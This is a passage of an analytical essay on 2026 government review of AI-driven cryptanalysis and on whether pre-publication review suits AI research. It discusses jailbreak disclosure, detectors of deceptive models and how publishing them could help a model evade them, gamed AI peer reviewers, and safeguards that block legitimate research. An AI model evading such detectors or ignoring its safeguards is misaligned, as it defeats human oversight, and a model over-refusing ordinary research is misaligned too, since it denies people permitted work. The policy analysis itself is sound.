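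A clearance rule would force companies that recruit worldwide to seek exemptions or reserve their most important research for American staff. One source said that the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and then bar them from reading it. The Army's 1987 secrecy order on Shamir's work in Israel caused a similar absurdity, and although the government soon withdrew that order, a standing rule would routinely create such cases.

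The word "significant" would also need a definition. Adleman's 1980 grant required him to report anything "potentially classifiable" without defining the term. An AI company would have the same problem more often, because codebreaking advances partly through small improvements whose importance becomes clear only when somebody combines them. The NSA might miss something important if the company reported too little, but would in effect be supervising the research if the company reported everything.

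### The NSA's wider part in reviewing models

Beyond cryptography, VandeHei reported that the NSA examines, and occasionally slows, unreleased AI models "more thoroughly than publicly known", and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models or explain what the government had found wrong with them. The one public case that resembles his description is the Commerce Department's June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models.

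VandeHei attributes the NSA's role to its being the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models by attacking them, or to deal with a sudden failure of encryption. He thinks this almost certainly influenced President Trump's choice of Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Task Force". As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton oversees the NSA.

If this account is right, the NSA may not depend on companies to report their findings. An agency with access to an unreleased model could use it to study ciphers and make the discoveries itself. A rule on reporting significant findings would then mainly give the agency the work of the companies' own experts, including results it had not thought to look for.

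VandeHei called the cooperation "smart, proactive thinking", but he could not say why the administration kept its heavier regulation of models secret.

### The NSA's reply and Anthropic's new limits

The NSA answered the press on 8 December, saying that foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" the companies' models, research and people, and that it was working with the companies to defend them. Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, quotes the agency as saying it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and that its help would let companies develop their technology "at full speed with confidence".

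The denial was narrower than it may sound. DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their research on cryptography. It also did not address the proposed clearances or the first look in the passages that reporters quoted. An official could believe that a halt in one sensitive field does not slow AI as a whole. The agency did not immediately respond to a request for further comment, according to another Reuters story, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026).

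On the same day, Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* barred customers from using its Claude models to develop new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems that keep such cryptography secure. Automatic safeguards now block these requests on three Claude models. Customers can still use Claude to add encryption to an app or look for bugs in cryptographic code. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards may also block legitimate work, including the design of new ciphers and research in number theory and computational complexity.

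The announcement refers to the joint statement, in which the two companies promised more safeguards. It does not attribute the change to the NSA, although limits on commercial users were among the measures Reuters had reported two days earlier.

The limits apply even to customers whom Anthropic has vetted for dangerous work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program loosens the safeguards for security professionals in three tiers. The highest tier is for teams of up to 25 people who are authorized to test systems such as power grids and interbank networks by attacking them, and Anthropic reviews their applications together with the US government. Teams approved for this tier still may not ask Claude for a new way to break a standard cipher.

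Anthropic expects the change to affect fewer than six in every 100,000 sessions (0.006 per cent) on Opus, its main model for everyday work. But nearly all sessions have nothing to do with codebreaking, so this figure is a poor guide to the effect on cryptographers. If ten sessions in every 100,000 involved serious cryptography research, blocking five of them would stop half of that research and still be within Anthropic's estimate.

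On 8 December, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further than the reported rules and suggested that companies might leave certain dangerous abilities, including breaking encryption, to government institutions and national laboratories. The government would then own the findings from the start, so it would not need a first look at them.

### Theft by foreign spies

A method of breaking a cipher is unusually easy to steal. It may fit into a few pages, and a spy could memorise the central idea, whereas a large AI model consists of enormous files that take a great deal of computing equipment to run. The thief could then use the method without anyone noticing. According to VandeHei, one fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the companies' work and advance its own codebreaking. The basic argument for a pause is that a method cannot leak if nobody has found it.

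New encryption would not fully repair the damage, because it cannot protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. But secrets lose value with age, so if foreign codebreakers get a method in 2030 instead of 2027, many of the messages they have stored will no longer matter much.

The NSA can also point out that it warned the public soon after the companies came to it. Talks began in the summer of 2026, and by December the agency had told the public to change its encryption, sooner than the companies had expected. By contrast, the designers of DES kept their knowledge of differential cryptanalysis secret for about sixteen years.

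The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) counters in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* that the companies have put far more effort into AI in general than into codebreaking. A spy who stole the model could use it to repeat the research. Pausing work on ciphers therefore removes one target for theft but leaves a more valuable one, the model itself. The NSA says it is also helping to protect the models. If it succeeds, the same protection should cover a few pages of mathematics, which would weaken the case for a pause.

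### Who should decide

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported government control in a podcast on 6 December, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes at length. He argued that cryptographers have to look for attacks to make a new cipher resistant, and that those attacks can often be used against older ciphers that people still use. Even purely defensive work therefore produces dangerous knowledge. He said somebody has to decide the order in which researchers find attacks, check new algorithms and tell users, and "who sees what when". Altman thought the government was right to claim these decisions because encryption is so important to national security.

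Altman's argument for coordination is good. A company that published on its own schedule could expose every bank that had not yet changed its systems, and it has no authority to weigh that risk against an intelligence operation it knows nothing about. But it does not follow that the NSA should be the coordinator. The agency also reads foreign messages, so it may want to delay a warning that other users need.

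Soghoian would prefer NIST to speak for the government, and he wants officials to brief cryptographers and allow them to talk. He thinks the official silence itself costs money, because organisations panic when they do not know which systems are weak, and replacing computer systems in a panic is expensive.

Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, would accept part of the arrangement. She welcomes closer coordination between the companies, the security agencies and cryptographers, and thinks researchers should disclose threats to existing systems responsibly, particularly when others need time to prepare. But she distinguishes being careful about disclosing discoveries from slowing the research that produces them. People trust a cipher because experts have spent years openly trying to break it. If the experts stop trying, the cipher is no stronger,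 and its users know less about how secure it is. By this reasoning, letting the government see findings first could be acceptable even though pausing the research is not.

Goldwasser disclosed that she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products. Her argument does not depend on that interest, but she says little about theft, the NSA's main reason for wanting less research, not just later publication.

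### How long a pause could help

Soghoian's objection is practical. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters, because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. The December findings partly support him, since two companies working separately found weaknesses within the same few months, and a third with a similar model might too. But the two companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses.

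Mowshowitz replies that governments have restricted mathematics for decades and can, in practice, largely ban this kind of research. The two men are partly talking about different things. If the reports are right, an NSA request was enough to stop three American companies, but the agency has no such influence over a laboratory in Beijing.

How much this matters depends on how far behind the foreign companies are. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates of only 90 days for Chinese models. The investor Nic Carter, whom Mowshowitz quotes, put the gap at six to nine months, while Mowshowitz's own guess was closer to twelve. Suppose that the American companies stopped in early October 2026 and that Chinese ones will reach the same level after one of these gaps:

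| Estimated gap | Chinese models reach the October 2026 level | Compared with the end of June 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have replaced their encryption |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | early January 2027 | almost six months before |
| 6 to 9 months | April to July 2027 | from nearly three months before to just after |
| 12 months | October 2027 | about three months after |

These dates are rough. The general gap between models may not match the gap in codebreaking, which also depends on how hard a company works on it. If the companies made their findings in the summer, every date moves forward. Most organisations will also take longer than Anthropic and OpenAI to replace their encryption.

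A pause in America doesn't change any of the dates in the table, because Chinese companies will reach that level whether or not American companies are working. It can prevent the theft of methods that American companies would otherwise have discovered in the meantime, but defenders learn less about what is coming. Mowshowitz lists the drawbacks: nobody knows in advance which systems will fail or when, it is harder to persuade people to prepare, and new attacks could follow quickly once the companies resumed work. One of Reuters' sources complained that leading American companies were at a virtual standstill just when weaknesses in older algorithms most needed attention.

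Mowshowitz would still accept a pause "if the consequences are bad enough", and he thinks the government is best placed to judge whether they are. He thinks a pause on codebreaking alone would gain between a few months and a year or two, because models that improve at everything else will also improve at breaking codes. In his view, a longer delay would require slowing AI development as a whole.

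### What academic cryptographers could lose

Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, was writing an essay against the proposals when Anthropic announced its new limits. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), he accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate. But he fears that restrictions on AI models will give the NSA what it has sought at various times for half a century, an end to independent cryptography research, without the agency having to win a court case or a vote in Congress.

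He expects defenders to be harmed first. Engineers who must find vulnerable systems and design replacements would lose a powerful tool when they most need it. He thinks large companies could probably negotiate exceptions, but start-ups and independent researchers could not. At universities the effect would seem trivial at first, because professors would just go back to pen and paper. Later, some would move to Europe, and others would join AI companies and do research that was effectively secret. Gifted foreign students would choose other countries.

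Grubbs's evidence is still thin. He reports that AI models have refused to help colleagues with ordinary research that the models would have helped with a few weeks earlier, but he does not say how many colleagues or which models. His forecasts also assume that broad limits will last and that other companies will adopt them. Academics can use models with published weights, though these are often less capable.

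He has nonetheless identified a weakness in academic researchers' position. In 1980 American cryptographers depended on two funding agencies, and today's researchers increasingly depend on models from a few companies. A company can withdraw access by changing a policy, and researchers have no First Amendment claim against a private business acting on its own initiative. If AI now finds weaknesses that people miss, academics who cannot use it will be unable to check what the companies and the NSA say about a cipher.

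### Comparison with the scheme of 1981

Nobody had to follow the voluntary scheme. The reported pause also began with a request, but the NSA made it to companies, whose staff had to stop whether or not they agreed. Merkle was in that position at Xerox in 1989. Anthropic's new policy also binds customers who never dealt with the NSA. Clearances would restrict researchers even more, because anyone who accepts one signs a secrecy agreement much like the one that bound Frank Snepp at the CIA.

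In the 1980s the NSA saw only papers that authors had chosen to write and send. Under the reported proposals it would see findings that nobody had written up for publication, and VandeHei's account suggests that it already examines whole models. Such access would address the agency's old fear of missing a single "blockbuster" paper, at least for discoveries made inside companies that comply.

Authors who disagreed with the NSA in 1981 could ask a committee for a second opinion and then decide for themselves. None of the public accounts from 2026 mentions a comparable body. A company could refuse the NSA's request or challenge a formal rule in court, but it might hesitate because the government can also restrict its exports and delay its models. Customers can report a block they think is mistaken to Anthropic, which decides whether its own safeguard was wrong. Foreign cryptographers who lost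 access to their work would have no obvious body to appeal to.

The Study Group published the 1981 procedure in full, together with Davida's dissent. In 2026, only anonymous sources have described the proposed rules, and the companies will not say exactly when they made their discoveries. Outsiders do have better evidence of the danger than the Study Group had, because two companies have publicly confirmed that it is real. But in 1982 anyone could learn how many papers authors had submitted and how many had raised concerns, whereas neither the government nor the companies have said how many findings the NSA has received or how many models it has delayed.

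## Whether the cryptography precedent carries over to AI research

Copying the 1981 scheme in AI might occasionally keep a dangerous finding from being published without burdening researchers much. Some AI findings could help people do serious harm, and nobody can recall a paper after publication. In cryptography, authors sent the NSA hundreds of papers and rarely had to change anything.

At least one proposal would make pre-publication review compulsory. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, includes such review among 28 ways to check that countries are keeping an agreement to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human abilities. Organisations and researchers whose work comes close to the forbidden kind would submit their results to inspectors, who might use automated classifiers to review them faster. Scher cites the Atomic Energy Act and the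 Invention Secrecy Act as precedents, both of which are much harsher than the voluntary scheme.

Wallerstein warned in 1982 against assuming that the voluntary scheme would suit other fields. He named three features of cryptography that he thought other sciences lacked:

- The field was tiny. A few dozen researchers, most of them working colleagues, published fewer than 100 papers a year.
- The NSA was technically competent and used cryptography itself.
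- Few papers threatened the agency's work.

The argument for AI review also depends on some premises that Wallerstein did not list. The danger must come from the paper itself, nobody else can be about to find the same thing, and withholding the paper must hinder attackers more than defenders.

### How many papers someone would have to read

The first NeurIPS conference, in 1987, had 90 papers in its proceedings, about as many as public cryptography produced in a year at the start of that decade. NeurIPS is now the largest machine learning conference, and its main track had 7,896 papers in 2026, according to Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*. The two other big conferences, ICML and ICLR, had 6,352 and 5,355, bringing the total to 19,603. Journals, smaller conferences and papers that researchers only post online add many more, so 30,000 a year is a low estimate for the field.

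If an expert needs eight hours to judge whether a paper is dangerous, reviewing 30,000 AI papers would take 240,000 hours. A full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year, so finishing in a year would take about 130 people. At the same pace, 100 cryptography papers would have taken 800 hours, less than half of one person's working year.

The real load would be heavier, because a security reviewer has to see papers when authors submit them. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 submissions that year, up from 9,467 in 2020, and the conference accepted about a quarter of them. If the other two conferences are similarly selective, the three together receive around 80,000 submissions a year, which would take about 350 people to read. Many of these are resubmissions of the same paper, so the true load is somewhere between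 this estimate and the one based on accepted papers.

Even 350 people is not many for a government. Tens of thousands work at the compound that houses the NSA, according to VandeHei. Conferences also recruit reviewers in large numbers, and NeurIPS (2025) lists 21,921 for technical review and another 641 for ethics. The volume of papers alone therefore does not rule out the proposal, though it makes the job very different from reviewing cryptography research. The government would have to hire experts in every branch of AI, and most of them could earn more by doing the research.

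The number of researchers may matter more than the number of papers. Scher puts the number of people relevant to frontier AI between thousands and tens of millions, and considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate. Inman could win over Hellman by talking to him privately, and many of Hellman's colleagues knew one another, but nobody can privately persuade tens of thousands of people in dozens of countries.

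Reviewing only what the leading companies publish would shrink the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models from 2025, of which companies made 87. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba alone made 42. A small staff could read everything these companies publish, at least in the countries where it had authority.

But the companies already leave much of what a reviewer would look for out of their papers. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without the training code, and several of the largest developers no longer disclose a model's size or training data. A reviewer of papers would therefore learn least from the most knowledgeable people. If the NSA wants a first look at findings rather than papers, this is a good reason for it.

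Reviewing only companies would also miss ideas from smaller groups. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic improvements used in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took less computing power to develop than eight H100s, a common type of AI chip, can supply. A university department can afford that. This does not mean that half of the important ideas come from universities. Scher also cites evidence that some of the most valuable improvements work differently at large scale, where companies have the advantage.

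AI reviewers would reduce the human workload much more. Suppose that one in every 100 papers is dangerous, or 300 of the 30,000, and that a screening program catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It would pass 1,755 papers to human experts, and a staff of eight could read them all. About 85 per cent of the flagged papers would be harmless, so most of the researchers who got a worrying letter would have done nothing to deserve it. The program would miss 30 dangerous papers, and one of them might be the "blockbuster" that the NSA feared.

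A single AI reviewer could also make the same mistake every time. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) describes a possible repository that would host only papers vetted by an AI agent over several rounds, and warns that such reviewers could narrow the range of opinion in science. In a security screen, a reviewer that consistently missed one kind of risk would let through every paper that posed it.

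Authors may also learn to manipulate the screen. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) reports that authors can easily reword their work to win better reviews from AI models, and that the changes look like ordinary editing. Those reviews judged scientific merit, but similar rewording might hide a dangerous result. This matters mostly for a compulsory scheme, because an author who wants to avoid the reviewer under a voluntary one can choose not to submit.

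### Who could do the NSA's job

When the NSA reviewed a cryptography paper, it could tell whether the result would harm its own work, because it knew which ciphers the United States relied on and which foreign ones it could read. No agency has comparable knowledge of AI research as a whole. One AI paper might help people write malicious software and another might help them design a pathogen, but the officials who understand malicious software know little about pathogens.

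If VandeHei is right about the NSA's skill at testing AI models, the agency could review research on codebreaking and computer attacks. A health agency could review biology research, and other agencies could cover other dangers. But a better general training method might improve a model's abilities in all these fields at once, so none of these agencies would be the natural reviewer. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that much AI research aims at very general capabilities, which makes its risks hard to assess in advance.

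The NSA was competent but also had a conflict of interest, because it reads foreign messages by exploiting unfixed weaknesses. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses that AI companies reported in 2026, and says that only people with access to classified information can tell. He says many cryptographers see the NSA as a malicious actor, but he also found it the most useful source of technical information during the December alarm.

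The mistrust stems partly from Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted and NIST approved in 2006. Anyone who knew a secret relationship between two constants in the standard could use some of the output to predict the rest. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had planted this weakness deliberately, and NIST withdrew the method the next year. Kostyuk and Landau (2022) trace the affair and its aftermath.

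When an agency that benefits from a weakness reviews a paper about it and asks for a cut, the author cannot tell whether the result endangers the public or only inconveniences the agency. The same would be true in AI. Suppose researchers find a way to make a chatbot reveal other users' conversations. An intelligence agency might want to use the flaw against foreign officials, and would then have a reason to discourage the researchers from publishing it or any defence against it. The agency's advice could still be useful, because it may know things about attackers that nobody else does, but someone without a stake in the weakness should decide what is published.

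*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out a procedure that would help. A committee decides on each restriction, and its members sign an entry in a public log. For stronger claims, a company must include a named outside reviewer. If someone contests the decision, a second committee reconsiders it, and at least half of its members must be new to the case. This gives authors more protection than the five-member committee did in 1981, when the NSA's director chose two of the members. The proposal is meant to keep concerns about dangerous information from becoming "a cover for selective opacity".

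A public log might itself reveal too much. In December 2026 the NSA published guidance on which ciphers to replace, without saying which ones the companies had weakened. According to Soghoian, the software engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from that guidance that the discovery might be a way to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. A log could reduce this risk by recording who imposed a restriction and for how long, but not the technical reason. The author would then have to take the reason on trust, as in 1981.

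### How many papers would cause trouble

The NSA objected to two of the first 46 papers. At that rate, 30,000 AI papers a year would produce about 1,300 objections, or 25 a week. The agency could settle two cases by talking with the authors, but it would need written rules and an appeals process to handle 1,300.

There is no good reason to expect the same rate in AI. It could be far lower, since many papers report small gains on a standard test. A rate of one in a thousand would mean 30 cases a year, which a small office could handle. The rate depends on what counts as a problem, and that was easier for the NSA to judge because it was asking whether a paper would interfere with its own work, while an AI reviewer has to guess what other people will build.

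In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) recommend that reviewers judge a paper by the family of models and methods likely to follow from it. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, some critics said its text was too hard to control to be useful for disinformation. Other groups soon began to remove that obstacle by building models that accepted a headline or similar instructions.

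This is sensible advice, but it makes Wallerstein's third condition much harder to meet. If a line of research is sensitive, so is nearly every paper that advances it, including many that would be harmless alone. A reviewer who considers where research is heading will therefore probably find more than a few problem papers.

### What a reader could do with the paper

A patient reader could work through Diffie and Hellman's key exchange with pencil and paper, but would need chips, data and engineers to use a paper on training large AI models. This suggests that reviewing AI papers would be the wrong safeguard, and that governments should worry more about the finished model's weights and the computers that run it.

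Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. The zone differs for each part of a release. A scientific insight helps a strong laboratory that had not quite reached it. Code helps less skilled people, because experts could have written it from the paper. Model weights help anyone who lacks the money to train a model. A criminal gang, for example, gains little from an insight about training but a great deal from a capable model it can download.

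On this view, reviewing papers mainly keeps ideas from well-equipped rivals, such as foreign governments and competing companies. These rivals are also the most likely to discover the ideas on their own.

Still, some AI findings are as compact as a cipher. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards can be used without any equipment. Using a paper also takes less skill than it once did, because AI agents can write much of the code that used to require an engineer. So more of the danger again comes from the paper itself, at least for methods that need little computing power.

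### How long before someone else finds it

When the Study Group proposed voluntary review, The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* objected that "any competent mathematician specializing in the relevant fields" could do such work. If so, an American author who did not publish would only lose credit to someone else.

The evidence on how far behind rivals are in AI is poor, but it suggests a gap of months. Scher remarks in passing, without giving measurements, that what outsiders can learn from the open-source community is "perhaps several months behind the frontier". In December 2026, commentators' estimates of how far Chinese models lagged ranged from 90 days to a year. OpenAI and Anthropic independently found weaknesses in encryption, apparently at about the same time. By contrast, GCHQ had public-key cryptography for several years before outsiders published it.

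Much of the relevant research also happens outside the United States. According to Stanford HAI, China leads in AI publications and citations. It accounted for 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021. Few AI methods would therefore meet the Corson panel's condition that no unprotected source exists abroad.

The gap may shrink further as AI takes over more of the work. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect automation to speed up some sciences much more than others, and to help most where a computer can check the results. Testing a new drug takes years of trials, while a better circuit for breaking a cipher can be checked with a program that counts operations, as the contest to beat Google's circuit showed. Checking most AI research is more like checking the circuit, although the largest training runs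 remain expensive.

These gaps might grow if the leaders stopped publishing, because today's followers catch up partly by reading the leaders' work. Outside cipher designers fell further behind in this way while IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret. A disciplined group of companies could therefore probably gain a longer lead than the leaders have now. The present lag is little guide to how long such discipline would last when employees change jobs and foreign spies are trying to steal the results.

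Shevlane and Dafoe object to one common use of this argument. Researchers often justify publishing by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. But every group can say that about the others, and then nobody holds anything back. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This works if the field is willing to act together, but it doesn't help much against a laboratory that has refused to join. The Columbia physicists were in that position in 1939, when Joliot-Curie turned them down.

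### When withholding pays

Withholding a result helps only while it prevents more harm than it causes by weakening defences, and only until others find the result. If *h* is the harm avoided each month, *d* is the protection lost each month and *t* is the number of months before attackers get the result anyway, the gain is (*h* − *d*) × *t*. With *h* = 10, *d* = 4 and *t* = 6, withholding saves 36 units of harm. If attackers need only two months, it saves 12, before subtracting the cost of running the review. If *d* is larger than *h*, withholding causes net harm, which grows the longer it lasts.

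The formula treats each month as alike, but defenders usually need time to prepare. Suppose that attackers will discover a weakness on their own in six months, and that fixing it takes nine months from the day defenders hear of it. The finder can publish at once, tell nobody, or warn only the people who can fix it:

| Choice | Attackers know from | Fix is complete | Months of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
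| Publish at once | the start | month 9 | 9 |
| Tell nobody | month 6 | month 15 | 9 |
| Warn only those who can fix it | month 6 | month 9 | 3 |

Even if defenders notice the first attack immediately, telling nobody delays the danger without shortening it. If the attackers go undetected for a year, telling nobody is much worse than publishing. A private warning works best, provided the recipients keep it secret.

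A pause in research, like the one the NSA reportedly requested in 2026, has much the same effect as keeping a discovered weakness secret, because defenders cannot fix a weakness that none of them has found. General advice to replace old encryption still helps, since users can follow it without knowing the weakness.

The answer changes if no fix is possible. Publishing then creates a danger that lasts indefinitely, while withholding the work gives six months of safety and does little harm to defenders. So a reviewer has to know both how dangerous a problem is and whether it can be fixed.

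### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe built their framework around this comparison. They ask whether publishing a result will, on balance, increase misuse or reduce it. For attackers, two things matter:

- Whether they would get the knowledge anyway. They might discover it themselves or learn it from other attackers, in which case publication adds little.
- Whether they can use it. They have to notice the paper and understand it, and the paper has to contain enough to act on. Some defensive research also helps attackers, for instance by showing them how a detector works so that they can avoid it.

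The same two questions apply to defenders. A paper that sounds the alarm is useful if nobody had noticed the problem, and redundant if everybody had. Three more factors affect how much defenders gain:

- How many additional people will work on a solution after reading the paper.
- Whether a good solution exists. A small change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be built into the way the system works. Sometimes it is enough to detect an attack.
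- How hard it is to spread the solution. One company can fix its own website, but millions of people may have to change their locks or habits.

The framework explains why computer security researchers usually favour disclosure. A programmer can often fix a software flaw within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and users receive it automatically over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Publishing after a short delay that gives the maker time to prepare the fix therefore tends to help defenders.

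Other weaknesses are much harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to an office building could work out the master key that opened every door. Locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility, because the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. Some viruses have no vaccine, and the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help people protect themselves from nuclear weapons.

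Shevlane and Dafoe thought that many misuses of AI would resemble the flaws in locks more than the flaws in software. In one fraud, criminals used AI to imitate the voice of a company's chief executive on the phone. They exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which can't be patched. A detector might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls and put up with false alarms. Attackers can also adapt. When the team behind Grover, a model that wrote fake news, used a detector to filter out the articles it recognised, the remaining articles were harder to detect.

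They tentatively concluded from this that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They called the analysis preliminary and left out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, which might outweigh the harm. The framework does not weight its factors, so two people can apply it honestly and reach different conclusions.

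Their conclusion may fit 2020 better than 2026. They were thinking mainly of AI that imitates people, while much of the later worry concerns AI that finds software flaws, which programmers can correct. Weak encryption falls in between, because a replacement exists but takes years to install. This favours the partial disclosure that Anthropic and OpenAI chose in December 2026.

### A training method, a jailbreak and a safety technique

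The framework gives different answers for different AI findings. Take a cheaper way to train a powerful model, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) and a technique for catching a model that deceives its users:

| | Training method | Jailbreak | Safety technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Rival laboratories probably would, criminals probably not | Probably, because many people look for jailbreaks and share them | Often, but few have much use for it |
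| Can they use it? | Only with chips, data and engineers | Yes, by copying the text | Sometimes, to learn what to evade |
| Is there a fix? | No specific one | Often for a hosted model, but not for every downloaded copy | The technique is itself a defence |
| How quickly can the fix spread? | Does not apply | Within days, if one company runs the model | As quickly as other developers adopt it |

The training method is the best candidate for withholding on security grounds, since publishing it gives defenders nothing specific to repair. But withholding it would delay its spread only until a rival found the same method. It is also the finding a company would most like to keep secret for commercial reasons, so a company's claim that safety requires secrecy deserves suspicion. And if the method makes useful medical or scientific models cheaper, the public loses those benefits during the delay.

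How a researcher should disclose a jailbreak depends on who holds the model. If the company runs it on its own computers, the researcher should treat the jailbreak like a software flaw, telling the company first and publishing after it is fixed. If people have downloaded the weights, no fix can reach every copy, which makes the case more like the master key. Some jailbreaks also exploit something basic about how models work, so blocking one wording leaves many others. Publishing the general weakness without a ready-made prompt would warn developers while giving less help to people who only want a prompt to copy.

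Safety techniques have the strongest case for publication. A company that keeps one secret protects its own model, while its competitors release models without that protection. The main reason for caution is that a detailed account of a detector may help someone train a model to avoid it. Researchers can reduce this risk by explaining the method but withholding the exact version in use. If the method works only while nobody knows about it, other researchers need to know that, because a capable model might discover the method without reading the paper.

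A single review office would have to apply all three of these policies and often decide which one a paper fell under. The same paper can describe a safety technique and reveal a jailbreak used to test that technique.

### Arguments for and against openness in 2026

Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, argues that limits on finding weaknesses could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. He wants to preserve open research along with responsible disclosure, in which researchers first tell the people who can fix a problem. His case is strong for encryption, because users can move to something safer, but it would be weaker for the training method.

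Openness also lets outsiders check what companies say. Stanford HAI warns that growing secrecy about training code makes it harder for researchers to reproduce results, audit how companies develop their models and test claims about safety. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly noted in 2020 that publication gives outsiders some view of laboratories' current projects. A review scheme that withheld papers would reduce this view further, unless it published a record of its decisions.

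Scher argues for restriction for a different reason, that more capable AI is dangerous whoever uses it. Scher thinks a treaty that limited only chips would fail because better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so countries would need to restrict research too. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher believes, most of the framework's questions about attackers and defenders become secondary, and even a well-meaning laboratory should not have the method.

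But reviewing papers would then be only a small part of enforcement, because a government that broke the treaty would not submit its results. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find hidden projects. Scher is unsure how well countries could verify such a ban, and acknowledges that careless or malicious officials could use these powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

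Some researchers have meanwhile worked out their own compromises. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) examines how public posts can affect the sources that AI search tools cite, which is useful to anyone who wants to manipulate the answers. It publishes the measurements on the grounds that companies already sold such services and defenders needed the figures more than manipulators did, but it withholds the templates for writing the posts. This reasoning is close to what Shevlane and Dafoe recommend, and it gives most weight to what attackers already have.

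*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) covers a more alarming subject, malicious programs that use AI to spread from one computer to another. The researchers disclosed their results to the Canadian government, planned for pre-publication review and access controls, and tried to limit the details that would help someone build a worm. They still intend to release their test environment so that others can work on defences.

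Both teams made these decisions about their own work. Researchers who want to publish have an incentive to believe that attackers already know enough, just as an intelligence agency has an incentive to believe the opposite. A competent reviewer with no stake in the outcome would be useful even without the power to stop a paper, but it isn't obvious where AI research would find such reviewers.
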